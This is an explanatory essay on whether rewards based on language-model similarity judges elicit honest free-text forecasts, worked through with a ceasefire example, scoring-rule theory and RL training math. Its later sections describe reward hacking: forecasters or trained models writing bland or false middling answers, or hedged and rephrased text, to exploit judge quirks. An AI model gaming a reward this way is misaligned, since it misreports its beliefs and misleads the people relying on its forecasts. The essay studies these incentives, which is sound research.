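# Whether rewards judged by language model similarity can elicit honest forecasts

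## What does it mean to pay for similarity, and what would count as an honest forecast?

A similarity reward depends on how closely a written prediction resembles a text describing what later happened. Suppose an aid agency asks in January, "How will the ceasefire stand in March?", and a forecaster answers, "The ceasefire will hold, with scattered violations in the north." At the end of March, the agency has a language model score the similarity between this forecast and a news summary of the month, from 0 to 1. The forecast might score 0.85 if the summary describes a truce that survived some shelling, and 0.4 if it describes a new offensive. The score determines the forecaster's fee or, if the forecaster is itself a language model, can serve as the reward in its training. In both cases, the open question is whether forecasters get the highest reward by writing what they believe.

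The forecaster's *belief* is the set of probabilities they assign to the possible outcomes, such as 60% that the truce holds with violations, 30% that it collapses and 10% that the parties sign a wider settlement. The *report* is what they submit. The *outcome text* is the news summary, and the *judge* is the model that produces the score.

Yes-or-no questions are much easier to score, and prediction markets consist mostly of them, but someone has to think of each question in advance. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, argue that the most important things to forecast, such as scientific breakthroughs and geopolitical shocks, are often possibilities that nobody listed. They also argue that training on yes-or-no questions often reinforces bad reasoning, because a model that reasons badly still has an even chance of answering correctly.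 Guan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenEP*, object that fixed answer lists leave out the detail that makes a forecast useful.

Long forecasts are hard to grade. Chandak and colleagues train models to answer in a few words and exclude long-form forecasts because it is "unclear how to grade these". A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". Recent trained forecasters such as *AlphaBet* (2026) give a probability for each option on a fixed list. A similarity reward seems to avoid this problem, since a judge can score the similarity of any two texts.

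Someone still has to produce the outcome text. For the OpenEP benchmark, Guan and colleagues had a language model search the news from the 15 days after each question and rank the articles by how likely they were to contain the outcome. Human checkers then picked out the relevant passages. A forecaster scored on such a benchmark is therefore predicting both the event and a journalist's description of it, including the choice of detail and emphasis.

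### Three kinds of judge

Older automatic measures count the words that two texts share, so they fail on paraphrase. For example, "the truce will collapse" and "fighting resumed along the border" share almost no words. The judges in similarity rewards are meant to compare meaning instead.

One kind is an embedding model, which turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists $u$ and $v$,

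$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Chang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting*, built a training reward this way. Their model writes several predictions in one response. Each prediction earns its highest cosine with any of the events that really followed, and the response earns the average, alongside further terms that pay for variety.

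A language model can also act as the judge and give graded scores. Guan and colleagues prompted models such as GPT-4 to score predictions on five dimensions. Accuracy is 1 if the prediction matches at least one aspect of the outcome and 0 otherwise, and completeness is the share of the outcome that the prediction covers. Relevance, specificity and reasonableness are scored from 1 to 5. Reasonableness depends partly on whether the prediction fits general knowledge and looks plausible, so a wrong forecast can still receive points for plausibility.

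The narrowest task for a judge is *answer matching*, a yes-or-no decision about whether a short answer means the same as the true one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "the FBI" when the recorded answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A program that checks for identical strings would mark that wrong. Chandak and colleagues used one language model as the judge in training and a larger one in evaluation. The two agreed on about 97% of gradings, and manual checks found them right at least 95% of the time. Those figures are for answers of a few words, which leave little room for partial resemblance.

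*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two requirements for a judge. A judge is "statistically aligned" if its scores track human ratings of ordinary texts, which is the usual test. It is "strategically aligned" if writers cannot raise their scores through changes that add no relevant information. Writers who are paid by score have a reason to look for such changes, and good agreement with human ratings on ordinary texts is weak evidence that they won't find any.

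Nearly all of this work concerns machines. The closest proposal for paying people is *Proteus* (McDonald, 2026), a design for a betting market on the exact words of a public figure's next post on X. Entrants stake money on a predicted text. The market counts the single-character edits needed to turn each entry into the real post, and the closest entry takes the whole pool, less a 7% fee. A prototype runs on a test network. In an invented example on a companion page, *The AI-Resistance Thesis*, three entries differ from a post about coding software by 1, 8 and 101 edits, and the entry that is 1 edit away takes the pool.

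McDonald stresses that edit distance is a "proper metric", meaning that it satisfies the mathematical rules for a distance. A proper scoring rule is one that gives forecasters an incentive to report truthfully, and a proper metric does not guarantee that. The payment also does not rise smoothly with similarity, since the entry that missed by 8 edits earns the same as the entry that missed by 101. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) describes the "mention markets" on future speech that the exchange Kalshi already runs. Traders there bet on whether a given keyword will come up in a company's earnings call, and an exact string match settles the contract, so the payoff is still yes or no.

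### Proper scoring rules

The theory of elicitation studies payments that draw out what people privately think. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace its central idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and to John McCarthy, who stated the general condition in 1956. Let $q$ be the forecaster's belief, $p$ the probabilities they report, $y$ what happens and $S(p,y)$ the payment. The rule $S$ is *proper* if, for every belief $q$ and every report $p$,

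$$\sum_y q(y)\,S(q,y)\;\ge\;\sum_y q(y)\,S(p,y).$$

Each side is an average payment over the possible outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's own belief. In words, a forecaster who expects the outcomes with probabilities $q$ can never expect to earn more by reporting something else. The rule is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$, so that every other report costs something. (Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, which turns the inequality round.)

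Take the yes-or-no question "Will the ceasefire hold until 31 March?" and a forecaster who believes 70%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. As a payment it becomes $1-(p-y)^2$. The forecaster expects

$$1-\left[0.7\,(1-p)^2+0.3\,p^2\right]=0.79-(p-0.7)^2,$$

which is highest at $p=0.7$. Now compare a payment that is linear in the stated probability: the forecaster receives $p$ if the truce holds and $1-p$ if it does not. This looks fair, since it pays more to whoever put more weight on the truth. But the expected payment is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$, which rises all the way to $p=1$.

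| Stated probability | Expected Brier payment | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 70% (the belief) | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Under the linear payment, anyone who thinks the truce is more likely than not should claim certainty, so their report reveals only which outcome they think is more likely. Elicitation theorists call what the best report reveals about a belief the *elicited property*. For the Brier payment, that property is the probability itself. The log score, which pays the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is strictly proper like the Brier score, but its penalty for false certainty has no limit.

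With a similarity reward the report is a text $t$, and the forecaster expects

$$\sum_{o} q(o)\,s(t,o),$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcome texts and $s$ is the judge's score. Nothing in this sum says which text is the truthful one. A sentence is not a list of probabilities, so before anyone can ask whether the reward is proper they have to decide which sentences count as faithful reports of which beliefs. For the belief above, a forecast that the truce will hold with violations leaves out the other 40%. A forecast that spells out all three outcomes with their odds is more faithful, but it may not look much like any news summary that could appear in March. The forecaster might even do best with a middling sentence that resembles every outcome a little.

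*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) extends the definition to text by requiring that truthful reporting of beliefs, including uncertainty, maximise the expected score. It studies human writers, students who review each other's homework, and scores each review by comparing it with the instructor's. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) points out that simply having a language model grade one text against another does not guarantee that truthful reporting maximises the expected score.

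### Three meanings of honesty

Properness concerns honesty in the sense of sincerity, which means that forecasters report what they believe. A sincere forecaster can still be badly wrong. For example, someone who reports being 90% sure that each truce will hold, and believes it, is sincere but overconfident if half of them fail.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives many ceasefires a 70% chance of holding, about 70% of them hold. A calibrated forecaster can still conceal information. Suppose 70 of 100 ceasefires will hold, and an insider knows which ones. If the insider says "70%" for each, they are perfectly calibrated but withhold nearly everything they know. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses an old decomposition of the Brier score in which one part measures whether probabilities match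 frequencies and another measures whether forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score gives the insider a reason to disclose what they know, because repeating 70% brings an average penalty of 0.21 and stating what they know brings none.

Third, readers care whether the text will mislead them. Suppose a forecaster writes that there is "a real risk of renewed fighting" and means 20%, but an official reads it as more likely than not. The forecaster may be sincere, but the official still comes away with a false belief. Free-text forecasts are more prone to this problem than numerical ones. A report can also mislead by omission. If it names only the most likely outcome, the reader may think that outcome is nearly certain.

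Elicitation theory addresses sincerity. It assumes that reports have an agreed meaning, which is reasonable for "70%" but much less so for a paragraph. It also bears on calibration because, as Wu and Hartline note, training a predictor with a proper score tends to make it calibrated. It does little to explain how readers will understand a report, unless the scoring scheme also specifies how people should read the text.

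### How a reward trains a model

A person can work out the best report in advance from the payment rule, but a language model usually learns what to report through reinforcement learning. In this training, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over the texts it may write in reply to a prompt. Reinforcement learning scores the policy's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For forecasting, developers use events that happened after the model's original training data ended, so they know the outcomes but the model does not.

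A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as a comparison between several answers to the same question. Suppose the policy writes four forecasts about the ceasefire and the judge scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's average, 0.6, from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of the group's spread, which is about 0.12 here. This gives roughly +1.6, 0, −0.8 and −0.8. Training then makes the first forecast more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second about as likely as before.

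After the division, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 become +1 and −1, just as scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would. If a similarity judge gives nearly the same score to every sensible forecast, small quirks in its scoring can therefore affect training as strongly as real differences in accuracy. Chandak and colleagues leave out the division to keep training stable.

Developers usually add a *KL penalty*, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty grows when the policy favours texts that the reference model would rarely write. Its purpose is to limit *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its measured score without getting better at the task. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, Lambert shows, the best policy is

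$$\pi^*(t)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(t)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the reference model's probability of writing text $t$ and $r(t)$ is the reward. Take two forecasts that the reference model would write equally often, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy prefers the better-paid one by about 2.7 to 1. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the ratio is about 22,000 to 1. Without any penalty, the policy's average reward is linear in the probabilities it gives to its texts. As with the linear payment for the ceasefire question, the maximum then lies at an extreme, and the policy should always write whichever text scores best.

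Each question resolves only once, so the average over outcomes in the definition of properness has to be taken across many training questions with similar evidence. Developers sometimes also tell the model the rule. The prompt in *AlphaBet*, for example, states that a proper scoring rule applies and that "overconfidence and reflexive hedging cost you". But training can't reinforce a truthful sentence that the policy never writes.

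## What answer earns the most under a similarity reward, and why is it often a bland one?

Suppose that at the end of March the ceasefire is holding (A), full war has resumed (B), or there is sporadic fighting (C). A forecaster gives A and B a 45% chance each and C 10%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each result has one outcome text and that the forecaster submits one of those three texts. The judge scores each text at 1 against itself. It scores A against B at 0.2, since peace and war have little in common, and C against either of them at 0.6, since sporadic fighting is partly like both.

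| Text submitted | Score if A happens (45%) | Score if B happens (45%) | Score if C happens (10%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the ceasefire holds | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| B: full war resumes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C: sporadic fighting | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 |

The forecaster earns the most by predicting the result they think least likely. They may even do best by predicting a result they think impossible. If C's score against A and B rises slightly, to 0.65, and the forecaster believes that A and B each have a 50% chance and C has none, then predicting either A or B earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60, while predicting C earns 0.65.

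The expected reward of a text $t$ is $u(t) = \sum_o q(o)\,s(t,o)$, the sum given earlier. The best report is the text that maximizes $u(t)$, so a similarity reward elicits a single text, the one with the highest expected similarity to the outcome.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2022) traces the study of such properties to Leonard Savage, who in 1971 considered how to elicit expected values. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the word "elicitable" in 2008 for a feature of a belief that some score makes the uniquely best thing to report. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) applied the idea to forecasts that consist of a single value, the closest numerical counterpart to a single predicted text.

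Gneiting uses a simulation to show that a well-informed forecaster who ignores the score can lose to uninformed ones. Three forecasters each make 100,000 daily predictions of a volatile asset price. A statistician knows the process behind the prices and reports the true mean each day, while an optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05. The pessimist beats the statistician on average absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and the optimist beats the statistician on error relative to the forecast, 0.87 to 0.97. A fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows what the statistician knows but works out the best answer for each score, and he beats everyone with 0.86 and 0.75. A ceasefire forecaster who writes down the most likely outcome without asking how the judge scores it is in the same position as the statistician.

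### How the form of the score changes the best answer

Under exact match, the judge gives a reward of 1 if the submitted text is identical to the outcome text and 0 otherwise. Then $u(t)$ is the probability of $t$, and the best report is the most likely text. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) notes that, for outcomes that can be counted, exact match is essentially the only score that elicits the most likely one. So if a judge gives some wrong answers more partial credit than others, a less likely answer will score better than the most likely one under some beliefs.

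Rewarding only exact matches is of little use for long texts, because any given paragraph has almost no chance of appearing word for word. The reward could instead be 1 when the similarity reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The best report is then the text most likely to be at least that similar to the outcome. Gneiting explains that for numbers, the best report is the midpoint of whichever interval of a given width is most likely to contain the outcome. He cites a rule from survival analysis that counts a prediction of two months as accurate if the patient dies between about one and four months later.

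Making the tolerance very small does not solve the problem. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) points out that with continuous outcomes, the score becomes zero almost everywhere as the tolerance approaches zero, so it elicits nothing. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) also shows a practical difficulty in simulations, where sample estimates of the true midpoint were poor and got worse as the tolerance shrank.

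An embedding judge can scale each text's embedding to length 1 and penalize a forecast by the distance between its embedding and the outcome's. If the penalty is the squared distance, the best report is the mean of the outcome embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. With the plain distance, it is the *spatial median*, the point with the smallest average distance to the outcomes.

An outcome with at least half the probability is always a spatial median, because moving a distance $d$ away from it adds $d$ to the penalty when that outcome happens and saves at most $d$ when it does not. Even then, the mean shifts with every change in the probabilities.

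Cosine similarity works like squared distance, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. The expected reward is

$$u(t)=\sum_o q(o)\,(e_t\cdot e_o)=e_t\cdot m,\qquad m=\sum_o q(o)\,e_o,$$

where $m$ is the average embedding. The best text is the one whose embedding points most nearly in the direction of $m$. Suppose two outcomes have embeddings at right angles and chances of 90% and 10%. Naming the likelier one earns 0.90, and a text pointing exactly along $m$ would earn about 0.906. Even here cosine favours a slight tilt towards the unlikely outcome, provided that somebody can write a sentence with that embedding.

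The table below applies these scores to the belief of 45%, 45% and 10%, treating the judge's original similarities as cosines. The forecaster still has to choose one of the three texts.

| How the judge pays | What it elicits | Best of the three texts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Most likely text | A or B (0.45 against 0.10) |
| Penalty equal to squared distance | Text nearest the mean embedding | C (0.72 against 0.80) |
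| Penalty equal to distance | Text with the least average distance | A or B (0.66 against 0.80) |
| Cosine | Text closest in direction to the average embedding | C (0.64 against 0.60) |
| 1 if similarity is at least 0.5 | Text with the most probability nearby | C (1.00 against 0.55) |
| 1 if similarity is at least 0.7 | Text with the most probability nearby | A or B (0.45 against 0.10) |

The belief and the judge's ranking of which texts are most alike are the same in every row. Replacing squared distance with distance, or moving a threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, changes the highest-scoring forecast from sporadic fighting to peace or war, though an engineer may think of either as a technical adjustment.

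### Why honest sampling does not pay

A language model can vary its answers. One might hope that training on similarity would teach it to write A in 45% of its answers, B in 45% and C in 10%, so that anyone could recover its belief by asking it many times. Let $\pi(t)$ be the probability with which the policy writes text $t$. It chooses without knowing the outcome, so its expected reward is

$$U(\pi)=\sum_t \pi(t)\,u(t)\;\le\;\max_t u(t).$$

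The inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. The two sides are equal only if the policy puts all its probability on texts that tie for the best. Honest sampling ($\pi=q$) can therefore be optimal for an uncertain forecaster only if every outcome text they think possible ties for the best. Even then, always writing one of those texts earns just as much, so honest sampling is never strictly best. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, prove that, for decisions in general, choosing at random never does better than the best single choice.

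In the ceasefire example, honest sampling earns 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.64 = 0.604, less than the 0.64 from always writing C. In general, with a cosine judge, honest sampling earns $m\cdot m=\lVert m\rVert^2$, while a text whose embedding pointed exactly along $m$ would earn $\lVert m\rVert$. The length of $m$ is below 1 whenever the possible outcomes have different embeddings, so its square, the reward for honest sampling, is smaller. In this example, honest sampling earns 0.604 and the text along $m$ would earn about 0.78.

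A KL penalty spreads the policy's answers over more texts, but their frequencies still don't match its beliefs. Suppose the reference model writes the three texts equally often. The best policy then writes C about 43% of the time with a penalty strength of 0.1, and about 96% of the time with a strength of 0.01, although the belief in C is 10% in both cases. The frequencies depend on the judge's scores, the penalty and how often the reference model writes each text, so we can't read them as probabilities.

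The reward is linear in $\pi$ because the judge is given only one text at a time. Scores computed from the model's probabilities do not have this limitation. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained language models with the Brier score and the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to what happened by the Euclidean length of the vector of all the probabilities. The expected spherical score is proportional to the cosine between the reported and true probabilities. It is strictly proper because probabilities sum to 1, so two probability vectors that point in the same direction must be identical. Average embeddings have no such guarantee, since many different beliefs can average out to the same direction. Because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, these scores are hard to compute over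 whole texts, so Shao and colleagues apply them to the model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment, given the text so far.

### When a middling answer wins

Suppose A has probability $p$ and B has probability $1-p$, and the judge scores them at $b$ against each other. A middling text M scores $c$ against both, and the forecaster is sure that M itself will not happen. M earns $c$ for certain, and A earns $p+(1-p)b$. M therefore beats A when

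$$c>p+(1-p)\,b,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<\frac{c-b}{1-b}.$$

With $b=0.2$ and $c=0.65$, M beats A as long as A's probability is below about 56%. The same condition applies to B, so M is the best answer whenever both probabilities lie between about 44% and 56%. M can win more easily if the forecaster gives it some chance. For example, at $c=0.6$ and even odds, all three texts tie when M is impossible, and a 10% chance of M gives M the lead of 0.04 shown in the first table.

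The more outcomes are possible, the lower the similarity score a generic answer needs to beat a specific one. If there are $n$ equally likely outcomes, each scoring $b$ against every other, then naming one of them earns $1/n+(1-1/n)b$ on average. With $b=0.2$ this is 0.60 for two outcomes, 0.36 for five and 0.28 for ten. With twenty outcomes it is 0.24, so a generic sentence that scores slightly more than that against each outcome earns more than naming one. Forecasters tend to spread their belief over many outcomes when a question is open-ended, and a similarity reward then favours general answers.

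A forecaster who is sure of the event can face a similar incentive. They may be certain that the truce will hold but unsure which towns the news summary will name, how much space it will give to aid convoys and whether it will quote the mediator. The average in $u(t)$ covers all these possible summaries, so details that would appear in only a few of them may earn less than standard wording common to most, even when the forecaster knows the details are true.

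A similarity reward favours naming a specific outcome rather than giving a vague answer when that outcome is likely enough. Suppose that outcome A has probability $p$, scores run from 0 to 1, and every rival text scores at least $\delta$ less than A when A happens. Switching from A to a rival then loses at least $p\delta$ on average and gains at most $1-p$, so A is best whenever $p>1/(1+\delta)$. With $\delta=0.4$, A is guaranteed to be best when its probability is above about 71%. A can also be best at lower probabilities, and in the first ceasefire example 50% is enough.

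A steeper similarity score, which gives less partial credit, also prevents the middling answer from winning. If the payer squares the similarities in the first example, 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.2 becomes 0.04, so A earns 0.504 and C, the middling answer, earns only 0.424. But a steeper score is closer to exact match, which encourages the forecaster to announce peace or war outright and hide its belief that each has a 45% chance.

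People also care about risk, which the formula ignores. If A and B each have a 50% chance and C scores 0.6 against both, all three texts have the same average score. But A scores 1 if A happens and 0.2 if B does, while C scores 0.6 either way, so a cautious forecaster will prefer C. McDonald's winner-takes-all contest instead encourages bold guesses, because a middling entry that always comes second wins nothing.

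### How much the answer hides

A reader who knows the judge's similarities can work backwards from the answer to the belief, but not very far. In the first example, the difference between the expected rewards of C and A is

$$u(C)-u(A)=0.4\,\bigl(q_B+q_C-q_A\bigr),$$

where $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$ are the three probabilities. A beats C exactly when the forecaster thinks A more likely than not, and the same holds for B. They write C in every other case. The text "sporadic fighting" could therefore come from someone who is 90% sure of sporadic fighting or from someone who sees a coin toss between peace and war with a small chance of something in between. An aid agency would want to plan very differently for the two.

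Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when people choose from a finite list of answers. Frongillo and Kash describe a 2009 result by Lambert and Shoham that the beliefs favouring each answer form cells like those of a Voronoi diagram, such as a map that assigns every address in a city to its nearest post office. The cells have straight edges because the expected reward of each text is linear in the probabilities. For the same reason, a text that is best under two beliefs is also best under any mixture of them. Gneiting credits this principle to Kent Osband and uses it to show that some features of a belief cannot be elicited.

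One such feature is how sure the forecaster is. Someone certain of A and someone certain of B are both 100% sure. If a score made "100% sure" the best report for both, that report would also have to be a best report for someone who thinks A and B equally likely, who is not sure at all. So no score for a single report can elicit the degree of certainty by itself.

The forecaster could write the odds into the text, as in "45% that the ceasefire holds, 45% that war resumes, 10% that there is sporadic fighting." A similarity judge would score this like any other text, so it wins only if its average similarity to the three news summaries exceeds 0.64. Changing the numbers might hardly affect its score. Even a judge that read the numbers carefully could encourage the forecaster to misstate them. If the score rose in proportion to the probability the text gave to the actual outcome, the forecaster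 would face the linear payment described earlier, which favours claiming certainty.

### Maximising similarity on purpose

Machine translation has a long-standing method that maximises the same quantity. A translation model assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and software has to pick one. The most probable translation is often a bad one. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, cite earlier work showing that it is often much too short or even empty. The model spreads its probability thinly over a huge number of reasonable translations, so a strange one can be slightly more probable than each of them.

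*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* picks the translation with the highest average similarity to all possible translations, weighted by the model's probabilities. In the version Eikema and Aziz study, the software draws a set of sample translations, scores each candidate against the samples and keeps the one with the highest average. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) quotes a 2004 description of the result as a "consensus" translation that is "closest on average to all likely translations". If the similarity measure is exact match, the method returns the most probable translation.

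The method works well for its purpose. Eikema and Aziz tested it on translation between English and each of German, Romanian and Nepali, using a trained similarity measure called BEER. The translations improved steadily as the number of samples rose from 30 to 405. Their scores on BLEU, a separate measure of word overlap, improved at about the same rate, so the software was not merely exploiting BEER. Searching harder for the most probable translation, by contrast, is known to make translations worse. The pair's earlier paper, *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), explains that expected similarity can rank translations clearly even when their probabilities are almost equal, and that an empty translation would score very low under most measures because it is so unlike the rest. The favoured text may be bland because it has to resemble the likely ones, but it will rarely be empty.

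A forecaster could use the same procedure to maximise a similarity reward by having a language model write 100 news summaries that might appear in March, scoring each against all the others with the judge, and submitting the highest-scoring one. This requires no model training, and a human forecaster could do it with a laptop. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 405 samples require 164,025. Eikema and Aziz reduced the number of comparisons by scoring 1,005 candidates against only 100 samples each, which took 100,500 comparisons and gave better translations. *Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (2023), which describes the method with a neural network as the similarity measure, notes that it relies on the translation model's probabilities closely approximating how people translate. A forecaster's consensus summary likewise depends on the quality of their beliefs,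 but it does not reveal what those beliefs are.

The method suits translation because nearly all the likely candidates mean the same thing. Averaging over them removes odd wording and accidental errors, and the reader wants only one translation. In forecasting, the candidates may describe incompatible events, and a text halfway between them can describe something that appears in none of them.

### Is the typical outcome an honest answer?

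A defender of similarity rewards can reply that a central answer is a sincere answer to a different question. If the agency asks for the typical outcome, meaning the text with the highest average similarity to what might happen, then C is correct and the forecaster who writes it hides nothing. Gneiting's theory supports this reply. He argues that a payer must either disclose the score in advance or ask for a particular feature of the forecaster's belief and use a score that fits it. This is routine with numbers. Someone who reports that the average roll of a die is 3.5 is not lying, although no die can land on 3.5.

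The central reply works best when it correctly states something the likely outcomes share. Suppose a forecaster expects violations in either the north or the east, with equal probability, and writes "the truce will hold, with scattered violations". The sentence is less specific than either outcome but true in both cases. Leaving out details one doesn't know is ordinary caution, and most readers would call it honest.

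In the case of peace or war, by contrast, "sporadic fighting" would be false if the ceasefire held completely and would badly understate a full war. In the version with even odds, the forecaster is sure that sporadic fighting won't happen. A similarity score can be the same for a vaguer true statement and for a false statement that lies between two possibilities, because it measures resemblance, not whether one text follows from the other.

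Readers would also have to know what question the forecast answers. An official who asks how the ceasefire will stand and reads "there will be sporadic fighting" will think the forecast means fighting is likely. Numerical forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, whom Gneiting quotes, observe that forecasters asked for a "best prediction" may report a mean, a median or a most likely value, and that users sometimes presume it is the mean. Those terms have fixed definitions, whereas what counts as "typical" under a similarity reward depends on the judge. Squaring the judge's scores changed the typical outcome from sporadic fighting to peace or war.

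So the defence can succeed if the payer announces the judge and the rule and every reader interprets the forecast accordingly. It does not justify presenting the winning text as the forecaster's view of what will happen.

### Paying for probabilities instead

The payer can remove the incentive to disguise a belief by taking over the choice of text. The forecaster reports probabilities $p$ for the possible outcome texts. The payer computes the text $t^*(p)$ with the highest expected similarity under those probabilities, and pays the forecaster that text's similarity to the real outcome. If the forecaster's true belief is $q$, then

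$$\sum_o q(o)\,s\bigl(t^*(q),o\bigr)\;\ge\;\sum_o q(o)\,s\bigl(t^*(p),o\bigr)\quad\text{for every }p,$$

because $t^*(q)$ is by definition the best text under $q$. That single line proves that the payment is proper. Truthful probabilities lead the payer to choose the text that the forecaster would have chosen for themselves, and any other report leads to a text that is no better.

The construction is much older than language models. Grünwald and Dawid use it to turn almost any decision problem into a proper scoring rule, and *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same short proof. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) applies it to improper scores, including the linear payment for a yes-or-no question. With this change, the forecaster receives 1 if the side they rate above 50% turns out to be right, and 0 otherwise. They no longer have a reason to exaggerate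 70% into 100%, since both reports earn the same.

The payment is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives a forecaster no reason to prefer 70% to 51% either. The same happens with the ceasefire. A forecaster who believes the chances of A, B and C are 45%, 45% and 10%, and says so, leads the payer to choose C, for an expected 0.64. If they exaggerate the chance of A to 60%, the payer chooses A and they expect 0.60, which is 0.04 less. But if they report 5%, 5% and 90%, the payer still chooses C and they lose nothing.

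*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) states that strictness requires different beliefs to always have different best answers. A finite list of texts can't meet this requirement because there are infinitely many possible beliefs. Brehmer and Gneiting give numerical scores that do meet it, and for those scores the repair produces a strictly proper rule. For similarity judges, one alternative is to reward a whole distribution of answers and penalize it for similarity among those answers.

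The repair also adds work, because someone has to list the outcome texts to which the forecaster attaches probabilities. A similarity reward for free text needs no such list. A payer could have the forecaster supply the list, or could generate possible news summaries for each event, but the forecast would then no longer be a single piece of free text.

People and trained models may also respond differently when they have no incentive to report the true probability. A person who gets the same reward for saying 45% or 5% may well give the true figure out of habit or conscience. Reinforcement learning can't favour the true report when both get the same reward. If the model tended to state the wrong probability before training, the reward won't correct it as long as the wrong and true probabilities lead to the same text.

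## Which quirks of a learned judge can a forecaster exploit?

The calculations so far took the judge's scores as correct. When a forecaster torn between peace and war earned the most by writing "sporadic fighting", the judge had made no mistake, because sporadic fighting really is partly like both. Real judges also make mistakes, and forecasters can learn them. Write the score as

$$s(t,o)=s^*(t,o)+\varepsilon(t,o),$$

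where $s^*$ is the similarity that a careful reader would assign and $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error. The expected reward becomes

$$u(t)=\sum_o q(o)\,s^*(t,o)+\sum_o q(o)\,\varepsilon(t,o).$$

The first sum causes the hedging described above, and a more accurate judge would not remove it. The second sum is the judge's average error on the text $t$. Random errors would cancel over many questions, but a judge that overrates a certain way of writing tends to overrate it every time. A forecaster who writes that way gets a higher reward regardless of the outcome.

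A judge can be accurate on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose it scores most of 1,000 plausible forecasts to within 0.05 but overrates ten of them by 0.2. Those ten would hardly affect an ordinary accuracy test, yet anyone who looks for the highest-scoring text will probably pick one of them.

### Rewrites that raise the score

Xu and colleagues measured this weakness on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions, including one set of medical questions. They scored each text against its reference before and after rewriting the text. Some rewrites remove information, for example by deleting every other sentence, reversing the verdict or substituting a response to a different task, and these should lower the score. Other rewrites add no information, so they should not raise it.

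Four of the datasets come with human ratings of each text. Scores from language models prompted to act as judges agreed best with these ratings, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.63 on two sets of peer grading, 0.40 to 0.48 on summaries and 0.21 to 0.32 on medical answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the judge and the raters ranked the texts identically. BERTScore, which compares two texts word by word using embeddings, had slightly negative correlations on both sets of peer grading.

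The prompted judges did much worse on the rewrites that add nothing. Each judge was tested on 30 combinations of rewrite and dataset. The average score rose significantly in 20 of them for Claude Haiku 4.5, 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19 for GPT-5-mini and 26 for GPT-4o-mini. If the rewrites had no effect, chance would produce one or two significant rises per judge. The table adds up the four judges' results for each kind of rewrite.

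| Rewrite | Tests in which the score rose |
|---|---|
| Claims become hedged and noncommittal | 20 of 20 |
| Claims become as strong as possible | 19 of 20 |
| New phrasing, same meaning | 22 of 28 |
| More favourable opinion | 8 of 12 |
| Less favourable opinion | 7 of 12 |
| Meaningless filler at the end | 7 of 28 |

The rewrite in the first row, which turns "the method is effective" into "the method may have some merit", matters most for forecasting. It raised the score every time. On one set of long answers to questions, the gain ranged from 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations, depending on the judge. But exaggerating the claims or just rephrasing them raised the score almost as much. Since a language model wrote all three kinds of rewrite, the judges may give higher scores to its polished prose, regardless of how strongly it states the claims.

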